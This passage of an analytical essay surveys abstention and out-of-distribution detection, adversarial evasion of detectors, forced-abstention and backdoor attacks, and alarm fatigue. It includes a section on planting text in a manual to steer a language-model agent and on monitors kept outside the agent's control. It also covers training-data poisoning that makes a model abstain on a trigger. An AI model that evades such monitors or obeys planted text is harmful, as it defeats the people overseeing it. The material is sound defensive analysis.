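Gupta and colleagues tested the detector on two medical models. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye medicine, and the detector separated these questions from COVID-19 questions with an AUROC of 0.83 and from general medical exam questions with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA, which analyzes social media posts for signs of mental illness. False alarms stayed below the chosen limit at every threshold for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for MentaLLaMA.

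These are good numbers, but the detector was compared only with simpler versions of itself, not with energy or Mahalanobis distance. One of the comparisons is also puzzling. At layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA on the COVID-19 questions, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.53, while the p-value computed from it had an AUROC of 0.77. A p-value keeps inputs in the same order as the score, so the conversion alone can't explain such a jump. The cause might be a difference in how the two versions handled answers that never changed. The full method ignores any layer where the answer never changes, and if this happens in all three layers, it treats the query as familiar. It did so for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's queries. The extra computation is another obstacle, since one query can take up to about 18 extra runs of the model, each with a call to the judge.

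Part of the detector's success may come from recognizing a question's format instead of an unfamiliar subject. The exam questions it caught so well were all multiple choice. Among eye questions, 41% of those whose answers changed after the loss of ten neurons or fewer were multiple choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after the loss of more than 30.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

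*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes this kind of objection to the whole field. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. An airplane may happen to share some of the dog features, and the classifier will then confidently label it "dog". Softmax and energy scores measure uncertainty about which label fits, and the distance scores measure how unusual the features are, but neither gives the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

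They support this with experiments on images:

- Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model is unsure. Output-based scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
- Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, output-based scores let through over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.
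- A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance told dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

In the last case the network had discarded the information needed to tell the two animals apart, because its task never required it. To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have, and counted its remaining errors as irreducible. This slightly overstates the problem, since the classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have found differences it missed. The experiment also showed that selecting the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those features were different for each collection of unfamiliar images, so an engineer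 who doesn't know what will turn up can't choose them in advance.

The usual remedies help only in part. Combining output scores with distances improved results on some datasets but not others. Larger networks with more varied training did better, although even a very large one had over 5% irreducible error on a hard test. Another approach is to measure how much several networks disagree. Rabanser instead measures disagreement among versions saved during one training run, which takes less computation. Li and colleagues object that such disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulates. In their test, detection worsened as the training set grew.

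Showing the model unfamiliar examples in training seems a more direct solution. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A related method trains the model to be unsure on a large collection of outliers. This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that had been altered but still had a correct label. The invoice company's model could similarly recognize more job applications but make more mistakes on bills in the new format.

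Generative models can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs by estimating how probable each input is under the training data, but Li and colleagues found that a better model of the familiar data could be a worse detector. How likely a page is to be an invoice depends on both how probable it is among invoices and how probable it is among everything else that might arrive.

The objection is convincing against using these scores as a general test of unfamiliarity, but weaker against using them to decide when to abstain. Chow's rule uses the probability that the answer is wrong, so doubt about an ambiguous invoice's label is the right thing to measure, wherever the page came from. The company also doesn't want to hold every bill in the new format if the model reads them correctly. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or detect it. The objection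 is strongest for the job application, because no answer is right and the model's confidence may still be high.

### What familiar data alone can teach

No score would remove all of these failures. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a detector trained only on familiar examples can't, in general, approach the best possible error rate for every set of unfamiliar inputs that might turn up later, even as its training set grows. For example, suppliers sometimes send a quotation that looks exactly like an invoice. If one in a hundred pages that look like this is a quotation, the best policy is to accept them all, but if ninety-nine are, the best policy is to reject them all. The company can't tell which case it is in from training data that contains no quotations.

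Even without the overlap, detection can fail because any finite sample leaves gaps. A page that falls in a gap could be a familiar type that hasn't come up yet or something foreign. Fang and colleagues show that broad classes of detectors fail for this reason, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, extends the results to AUROC. They also prove that detection can work under extra conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

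Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply with a weaker standard, under which the number of examples needed may depend on the source of the data. Detection is still too hard to learn if all we know is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But if a known minimum distance separates them, a detector can use nearest-neighbor distance with k = 1, accepting only inputs that lie within that minimum distance of some training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

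The hard part is knowing whether such a distance exists in the features the detector uses. Li and colleagues' network put dogs and cats in the same region of its feature space, even though the animals differ in many ways. A model trained on many kinds of document probably represents a job application and an invoice very differently, but a model trained only to compare totals with purchase orders may not.

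### Thresholds on attacks left out of training

Network security is a practical test because new types of attack keep appearing. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, built a small model that assesses a network connection in about a millisecond. One output, the gate, estimates whether the connection is an attack. A second output labels the connection as "normal" or as a type of attack, and the system abstains from giving this label when the output's largest probability is below a threshold. Santillana repeatedly left one family of attacks out of training and then tested the model on that family, so any label it gave was wrong.

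On UNSW-NB15, a public collection with nine attack families, the choice of threshold involved a trade-off. At a threshold of 0.5, the system abstained on 37.5% of the unseen attacks, averaged over the families, and misidentified 55.0% as other attacks. At 0.99, it abstained on 97.3% and misidentified 0.66%. These figures cover only the families left out, and at 0.99 the system would presumably abstain on many familiar attacks too.

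On CIC-IDS2017, another public collection, no setting worked. The system almost never abstained at a threshold of 0.5, and even at 0.99 it abstained on only 17.8% of unseen attacks. Its top choice for 94.5% of them was "normal", typically with a probability near 1. The gap between the two largest probabilities didn't help either, since it was also near its maximum.

Giving an attack the wrong name has different consequences from mistaking it for normal traffic. When Santillana left denial-of-service attacks out of the UNSW-NB15 training data, the system abstained on only 2.8% of them, but the gate still separated them from normal traffic with an AUROC of 0.994, so an operator could have blocked them under the wrong name. On CIC-IDS2017 the gate also detected several unseen attack families well, but its AUROC for port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for openings, was 0.43, worse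 than guessing. The system classifies each connection separately, and one connection from a scan looks much like normal use. The evidence of a scan is in the sequence of connections, just as the evidence of a drift in invoice formats is in the sequence of invoices.

Setting the threshold at 0.5 treats abstaining as half as bad as an error. That judgment could be the same for both systems, but the probabilities don't mean the same thing in both. Familiar traffic in CIC-IDS2017 is so easy to classify that the network learned to give nearly everything a probability close to 1. Its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly on that traffic, but this did not constrain its confidence on attacks it had never seen. Probabilities can also become less reliable over time within one deployment. When Santillana trained on some days of CIC-IDS2017 traffic and tested on later ones, the average gap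 between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.04 to 0.40, and the other methods in the comparison deteriorated similarly.

Conformal p-values solve part of this problem because each deployment sets its cutoff from its own familiar data. A false-alarm limit of 1% then means the same thing everywhere, as long as the traffic doesn't change. But conformal p-values can't separate inputs that the underlying score doesn't distinguish. If a port scan and a normal connection both get a probability of 1.000, no p-value based on that probability will tell them apart. The guarantee also fails when traffic changes, as it does when new attacks arrive.

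Adding new data helped more than any threshold adjustment. Once analysts have labeled some examples of a new attack, engineers can add them to the training set as outliers. On UNSW-NB15, this raised abstention at the 0.5 threshold from 37.5% to 87.9%, with almost no loss on known attacks. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, but the gate's AUROC for port scans rose from 0.43 to 0.99.

Santillana also trained a version on malware files with "unknown" as one of the answers, using over two million examples of that class. When one malware family, wacatac, changed its form, the model recognized only 13% of the new files but labeled 85% "unknown". Offering the option without training on such examples achieves much less. TypeSafe's Jev, a commercial decision model with no special training on network traffic, was barely better than chance at spotting attacks in a sample of 2,021 connections.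 When Santillana added "unknown" as an option, Jev chose it for 0.35% of the connections.

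## Attackers who evade detection or force abstention

The attacks that Santillana left out of training were new to the model, but nobody had designed them to get past its abstention threshold. A determined attacker can study a detector and adjust to it. Someone who wants the company to pay a forged invoice tries to make it look ordinary, so that the model returns "pay" and no check holds it. Someone who wants to stop the company from paying its suppliers sends inputs that look strange, so that the model abstains as often as possible. A more sensitive detector hinders the first attacker but helps the second.

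### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Classifiers that label them correctly are very hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect them instead, which seemed easier and would let the model abstain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detectors they examined. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know which defense was in use.

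Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the task isn't much easier after all. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, if an attacker changes the image by any distance up to ε, either still labels it correctly or rejects it. We can then build a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
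2. If it rejects the input, search for an input within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original image is one and lies within ε/2. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. The converse also holds. Given a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, we can build a detector for changes of ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labeled neighbor within ε/2. The option to abstain therefore lets a model withstand changes roughly twice as large, but no larger.

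For a neural network, the search in step 2 could take impossibly long, so nobody would use this classifier in practice. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector for CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures, had a claimed success rate of 75% against changes of size 2.9. That claim implies a classifier that is right 75% of the time against changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier was right 30% of the time. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a similarly large improvement. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector.

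The theorem assumes that the attacker can change an input only by a limited distance, that the detector is fixed before the attack, and that rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error. It covers an invoice with a few altered pixels, but not one that a fraudster creates from scratch.

### Guarantees when the attacker can send anything

An attacker who can send any input seems even harder to stop. Every imperfect classifier misclassifies some inputs, and an attacker who finds one can send it thousands of times. A detector that examines each input separately and accepts the first copy will accept the rest too.

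Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get around this by letting the system look at a whole batch of new inputs before it decides which to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labeled examples, choosing it from some family of possible rules.
2. Collect a batch of new inputs, without labels.
3. Search the family for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
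4. Reject the inputs on which they disagree. Repeat until the search finds no such rule.

The method assumes that the correct rule belongs to the family and is the same in training and in use. The correct rule then agrees with the classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have continued. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source as those examples.

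With n training examples and n new inputs, the errors and the wrongly rejected ordinary inputs each make up at most this share of the batch, with probability 1 − δ:

ε* = √(2d × log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. If d is 10, n is 100,000 and δ is 1%, the limit is 5.9%, or about 5,900 invoices a day. Reducing it to 1% would take about 4.6 million labeled invoices and a batch of the same size. For a family as flexible as a large neural network, the limit can easily exceed 100%, in which case it guarantees nothing.

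Tramèr's theorem doesn't contradict this. His construction searches near an altered input for one that a fixed detector accepts, but Rejectron has no fixed set of accepted inputs until it has seen the batch. Its guarantee is also an average over the batch, so it can tolerate a few successful attacks, whereas Tramèr requires the detector to withstand every possible change to an image. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, compare the two results and attribute the difference to seeing the test inputs in advance. They also note that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues did poorly with deep networks under strong attacks. Their method, which combines abstention with access to the test inputs, succeeded on 73.9% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. The best earlier figure was 66.6%, but it was for classifiers that couldn't succeed by rejecting an altered image.

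Computing power also matters. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently weak defenders or a defense that withstands all sufficiently weak attackers. "Sufficiently weak" means having less than about the square root of the other side's computing budget, such as a million operations against a trillion. They also construct a task in which no efficient defender can detect the attack. An invoice version would show each total in plain figures and again in encrypted form, with the encrypted total being the true one. The two match on ordinary pages, so a model learns to read the plain figures. An attacker can change those, and nobody without the key can detect the change.

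A payment system often can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before deciding. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a stream in which an attacker inserts inputs among ordinary ones. The learner must answer or abstain on each input immediately, and finds out the right answer afterwards. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its mistakes and needless abstentions can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of inputs. Without that knowledge, they grow at least as fast as the square root, even for some very simple families of rules. In that case, a stream 100 times longer brings at least about ten times as many mistakes and needless abstentions.

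Edelman and Goel assign no penalty for abstaining on an attacker's input, and Goldwasser and colleagues set no limit on rejecting such inputs. If an attacker controls 20% of the batch in the example above, Rejectron could reject up to 25.9% of the batch and still meet its guarantee. Under both theories, abstaining on a malicious input counts as a success, even when the attacker's goal is to disrupt the service by forcing abstentions.

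### A monitor based on how machines wear out

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures both kinds of attack on the same system. In the main tests, a specialized model reads sensor data from a simulated jet engine and estimates its remaining life, capped at 125 cycles. A language-model agent then reads the maintenance manual and orders immediate maintenance, orders an inspection or takes no action. An attacker can tamper with the sensor data or plant text in the manual to make a failing engine look healthy, which could destroy it, or to make a healthy engine look worn out, which wastes money.

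ConfGuard uses the fact that an engine's remaining life can't rise. Below the cap, it falls by exactly one cycle with each cycle of use. A monitor that only checked whether each estimate was within a fixed range would miss an attack that raised a failing engine's estimate from 10 cycles to 80, because 80 is still in the range. ConfGuard's monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for an engine, adjusts each for the cycles since then, and finds the median. If the median is 70 and the tolerance is 20 cycles, a new estimate of 65 passes, but estimates of 110 and 30 go to a human planner. Rejected estimates stay out of the history, so a detected attack can't distort later comparisons.

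The tolerance determines how many false alarms the planners get. Setting it from individual readings doesn't work, because neighboring readings share 29 of their 30 cycles of data and because one rejection can lead to more. After a rejection, the history stops updating, so the monitor compares each new estimate with older and older ones. A version that used only the last five estimates was calibrated on individual readings to escalate 5% of normal readings, but it escalated 14%.

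Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole engine histories, adapting a conformal method. They run the monitor on each of m attack-free histories, record the share of readings it escalates, and widen the tolerance until

(sum of these shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 50 histories, the average share must be 3.1% or less. With fewer than 19, no tolerance satisfies the condition, so the monitor can never escalate. The result guarantees that, on average, a new engine that isn't under attack will have at most 5% of its readings escalated, provided its whole history resembles those used for calibration. An individual engine can still have a much larger share escalated.

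The monitor and its settings are kept on a control system separate from the agent, because a monitor that the attacker can alter or persuade offers no protection. Text planted in the manual might convince the agent that an engine needs immediate replacement, but it can't change the sensor data, the tolerance or the engine's history. A second outside check compares the agent's order with the one that a fixed policy derives from the estimate. This check cut the rate at which planted text changed the order's urgency from 29% to zero. On its own, though, it raised the success rate of sensor attacks from 54% to 88%, because it forced the agent to follow the corrupted estimate even when the agent would have cautiously ordered an inspection.

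The fixed policy is wrong as printed. It calls for immediate maintenance only if the estimate plus a margin of 27.89 cycles is below 25, which would require a negative estimate. The reported results make sense only if the experiments subtracted the margin instead.

### How far a covert attacker can get

Arunkumar and colleagues used all 10,196 readings from 100 test engines to calculate how often an attacker with one chance could cause a harmful order without triggering the monitor. With the fixed range, the attacker could make 52.9% of readings from healthy engines lead to needless maintenance, compared with 4.6% under ConfGuard's rule. The attacker's success rate at hiding a failing engine fell from 15.1% to zero. The monitor escalated 2.7% of normal readings, within the 5% target.

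They also compared the rule with other defenses, first against a fixed attack and then against an attacker who knew the defense and adapted to it. The last two columns give the share of readings from healthy engines that led to needless maintenance.

| Defense | Normal readings escalated | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Training on attacked examples | Cannot escalate | 3.7% | 48.5% |
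| Abstaining when the model is unsure | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| ConfGuard's remaining-life rule | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Mahalanobis distance appeared to detect attacks perfectly until the attacker adapted to it, as happened with the detectors in Tramèr's survey. ConfGuard's rule holds up better because its threshold is measured in cycles of remaining engine life. An estimate passes only if it is close to what the engine's history predicts, so there is a known limit to how far one undetected change can move the estimate.

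An attacker can still get around this limit by lowering the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted estimate enters the history used to check the next one. The estimate for a healthy engine could fall from the cap to "maintain now" in as few as four readings. An attacker who did this throughout an engine's decline succeeded on 63.8% of healthy readings, compared with 100% under the fixed range. Comparing new estimates with a value confirmed at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the confirmed value was too old to help much.

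The rule also depends on having a physical law to check against. Invoices have no comparable law, since a supplier's next bill can legitimately be ten times the last one. On real data from an air compressor in the Porto metro, the rule cut the one-chance attacker's success rate from 99.8% to 10.4%, but it had only two histories to calibrate on and escalated 7.5% of normal readings.

### Forced abstention and whether anyone notices

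Arunkumar and colleagues also reversed the attacker's aim, so that the attacker tried to trigger the monitor on every reading. The system then escalated 96.1% of decisions to a human, compared with 8% in the same tests without an attack. They put the cost of each escalation at $45, for half an hour of a planner's time. At 1,000 decisions a day, the attack would require about 480 hours of planners' time each day, or 60 people on eight-hour shifts, compared with 40 hours without an attack.

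They offer no defense but argue that the attack is "loud", meaning that the operator finds out something is wrong instead of acting on false estimates. This is an advantage when planners are on duty, because they can easily notice a jump from 8% to 96% and then inspect the sensors or switch to scheduled maintenance.

The argument is much weaker when nobody monitors the pipeline. If the invoice model just puts withheld invoices in a folder, the attack alerts no one, and the company may first hear of it weeks later from suppliers who haven't been paid. To detect the attack sooner, the company needs a system that counts abstentions, compares them with the usual rate and alerts a person who can act.

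Software could do the counting, but it would still need a safe way to respond. Leaving the monitor on would stop almost all work, as the attacker wants, while turning it off would make evasion easy. On the simulated engines, the fixed attack triggered needless maintenance for 70.2% of healthy readings when nothing blocked it.

A narrow attack may also go unnoticed even when someone tracks the overall rate of escalations or abstentions. On average, the monitor escalated 2.3% of each test engine's normal readings. If an attacker forced it to escalate every reading from one engine in a fleet of 100, the fleet's average would rise only to about 3.3%, still below the 5% target. A separate count for each engine would easily reveal the attack. Similarly, an attacker who blocks all 50 of a small supplier's daily invoices adds just 0.05 percentage points to the company's overall abstention rate. Arunkumar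 and colleagues suggest a statistical test for unusual escalation rates and limits for each machine, but have tried neither.

### Attacks through the fallback

Forced abstention does its damage through whatever takes over from the model. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe this with two formulas. If the model abstains on a share *a* of inputs, then

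average quality = (1 − a) × model's quality + a × fallback's quality

average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost

Suppose the invoice model is 99% accurate and passes difficult cases to a simple program that is 90% accurate. If an attacker raises the abstention rate from 2% to 90%, overall accuracy falls from 98.8% to 90.9%. If the difficult cases go to clerks instead, at 10 dollars per invoice, accuracy doesn't fall, but the daily cost of reviewing them rises from 20,000 to 900,000 dollars for 100,000 invoices. The company wouldn't have enough clerks, so most of the invoices would wait. The fallback therefore determines whether the attacker makes decisions less accurate or stops them from being made.

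Lorenz and colleagues attacked systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the model's answer. When it can't prove this, the system abstains. Their attacker tampers with training so that the model becomes unstable whenever a chosen mark appears in the input. In one test on handwritten digits, the certifier still approved 95.6% of ordinary images but only 10.5% of images with the mark. Corrupting as little as 1% of the training data could reduce the approval rate on marked images by up to 95 percentage points. The existing defenses they tried against such hidden triggers had little or no effect.

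A company that tests its model only on ordinary inputs would find nothing wrong. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose sign-recognition model came from a compromised supplier. A sticker on a road sign could then make the car hand control back to the driver. The attacker in this example is an outsider, but *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator can also make its own model falsely unsure about certain customers to deny them service.

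### Rate limits as a partial remedy

The company can limit how many invoices its clerks review from each supplier. Suppose the clerks can check 2,000 invoices a day. Without a limit, an attacker who sends 20,000 faint scans fills the queue for ten days. With a limit of 20 invoices per supplier per day, the same attacker takes up only 1% of the clerks' time. An honest supplier with a broken scanner will reach the limit too, but only its own invoices will wait.

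An attacker with 100 supplier accounts could still fill the queue, so the limit works only as well as the company's checks on new accounts. The limit also fails when the attack arrives through honest sources. Another example from Lorenz and colleagues is an app store that sends software to human reviewers when its malware detector can't give a certified answer. An attacker could put the trigger in a code library that many developers use. Those developers' apps would then overwhelm the reviewers, even though no single developer had submitted an unusual number of apps.

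The company also has to decide what happens to invoices over the limit. If the pipeline goes back to accepting the model's answer, an attacker can use up the limit with faint scans and then send the forgery. Chow's rule can lead to the same mistake. When the queue is full, a withheld invoice has to wait. If the wait stops a delivery, it costs 250 dollars by the earlier figure, compared with 200 dollars for an error, so under the rule the model answers every invoice. But the 200 dollars is an average for ordinary invoices. A large forged one could cost far more, and the attacker chooses which invoices arrive while the queue is full.

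In principle, letting a model abstain need not help attackers overall. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyzes a simple threshold classifier facing people who change their behavior to get the decision they want. If the designer chooses optimally when to abstain, the option never leaves the designer worse off, however large the loss from abstaining, because the designer could always choose never to abstain. But the optimal choice has to account for how attackers will respond, so a company that set its threshold using last month's ordinary invoices could still end up worse off.

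## Alarms, false alarms and who receives them

Forced abstention, like almost any other fault in a pipeline, does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Alarms are meant to shorten that time. An alarm consists of a condition that sets it off, a message about what is wrong, and a receiver who can act on the message.

An alarm's condition, message or recipient can each be at fault. On most 737 MAX aircraft, the AOA DISAGREE alert had a sensible condition and a crew ready to read it, but the software never displayed the message. The Air France pilots got a message that didn't tell them why the autopilot had disconnected. Even an accurate, detailed fraud warning achieves nothing if it goes to a clerk who can't stop a payment and doesn't know who can.

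A model can raise an alarm and still answer. Suppose the company's scanner starts to leave a gray stripe down every page. The invoice model can still read the totals, so it returns "pay" on each valid invoice and alerts the IT department before the stripe spreads to the figures. Keeping the two outputs separate is most useful when abstaining is disruptive. If holding an invoice would stop a delivery, the model should answer even when its confidence is low, but it can still send the purchasing department a warning, which takes someone only a few minutes to handle.

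But a warning can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. If the payment program sends money at five o'clock and the fraud team doesn't read the alarms until the next morning, an alarm about a forged invoice can help the company recover the money or block the next forgery, but it can't prevent the payment.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 10 of the day's 100,000 invoices are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest invoices. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%.

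In general, if b is the base rate (the share of inputs that are fraudulent), d the share of frauds that the detector catches, and f the share of honest inputs that it wrongly flags, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

People tend to leave b out when they judge a test by intuition. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones. Axelsson applied the same calculation to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

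With the invoice figures, too, catching every fraud would barely change the precision, while halving the false alarms would almost double it.

| Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of frauds, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every fraud, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
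| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, but checks only 500 payments to new bank accounts, 8 of them fraudulent | 7.2 | 4.9 | 59% |

For half the alarms to be true, the detector can wrongly flag only about one honest invoice in 11,000. The conformal method described earlier would need more than 11,000 familiar invoices for calibration before it could flag anything at that false-alarm rate.

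An easier way to raise precision, shown in the last row of the table, is to check only the kinds of invoices in which fraud is common. The detector is no better than the original, and it never examines the two frauds that use existing accounts. A second check on every flagged invoice can also help. If that check also catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two models trained on the same invoices probably don't.

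Alarms can be worth reviewing even when most are false. At 10 dollars per review, checking 1,009 alarms costs about 10,100 dollars a day, or 1,120 dollars for each fraud found. If the average forged invoice is for 20,000 dollars, the company saves far more than it spends, as long as the clerks recognize the forgeries.

### A detector's precision in live use

The base rate also explains why a detector can do well in tests and poorly in use. For example, a detector might catch 85% of harmful images and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If half the images in the test set are harmful, 98.8% of the images it flags there will be harmful. If one in 10,000 uploads is harmful, that share falls to 0.8% in use.

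This problem affects a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to find images of child sexual abuse. Online services already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but newly made images have no fingerprint on file, so a model has to estimate whether they show abuse. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing the classifier's training, performance and weaknesses. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it was the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release. The card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

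OpenAI therefore also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, since 1 divided by 0.52 is about 1.9. But this comparison is relative, so the share of flagged images that show abuse could rise from 10% to 19% or from 1% to 1.9%, which would mean very different workloads for the reviewers.

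Companies that tested the classifier early gave absolute figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the fal figure covers only high-confidence flags, a ban is a different test from a reviewer's confirmation, and abuse may be more common on one service than on the other. A third company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, a figure that doesn't measure false alarms.

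Precision also leaves out the images that raise no alarm. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At those rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups. Reviewers who see only flagged images could not notice this difference. The paper adds that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better.

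ROOST explains that OpenAI gives the classifier only to organizations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends that people review high-confidence or severe signals, and that each company write down who reviews reports, how urgent cases are escalated, and who can decide on action against a user. Reducing false alarms also matters here because reviewers have to look at distressing images, and every unnecessary flag gives them more to review.

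### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

All these plans assume that reviewers keep paying attention. Hospitals have some of the best measurements of what happens when reviewers stop, because bedside monitors sound constantly. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. About 380,000 were audible, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

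To find out how this load affects staff, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition required no action, and 99% required none on the ordinary ward. The more alarms requiring no action a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm.

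The study was observational, and Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that workload could explain part of the delay. A nurse may also have good reason to wait if the same loose sensor has already set off forty alarms. When 99 alarms in 100 require no action, treating the next one as unimportant is usually correct, and is a mistake only for the rare alarm that needs a response. This makes the problem harder to fix by telling people to concentrate.

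Alarms can overwhelm people even when something really is wrong. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The operators needed fewer messages, with the important ones first, and higher precision wouldn't have achieved that.

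The invoice company's 1,009 alarms a day come to one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Checking them at three minutes each would take six or seven clerks, who would see about 111 false alarms for every true one. Combining related alarms would reduce the load. If sixty new suppliers give the same bank account, the fraud team should get one alarm that lists sixty invoices. The model can also score each alarm so that clerks start with the most likely frauds. If the clerks miss 30% of the real frauds because they are tired of false alarms, the cost per fraud found rises from 1,120 to 1,600 dollars, and three forged invoices a day get through even though the model raised an alarm.

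### When only silence is punished

Some false alarms come from the incentives of whoever sends them. Banks have to report transactions that they suspect are money laundering, and they face fines if they don't. Government agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate. In the model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011), very high fines lead banks to report transactions that are barely suspicious, so the agencies receive more reports but learn less from them.

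A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a report costs a bank 50 dollars to write, and unreported laundering always comes to light. If a transaction has probability q of being laundering and the fine is F, the bank saves money by reporting whenever

q × F > 50

Now suppose the bank handles three kinds of transaction each day. A hundred have a 20% chance of being laundering, 10,000 have a 0.1% chance, and a million have a 0.001% chance. The agency can investigate 100 reports a day, and it picks them at random because they all look alike.

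| Fine | Reports a day | Laundering cases among them | Cases the agency can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $100,000 | 10,100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| $10 million | 1,010,100 | 40 | 0.004 |

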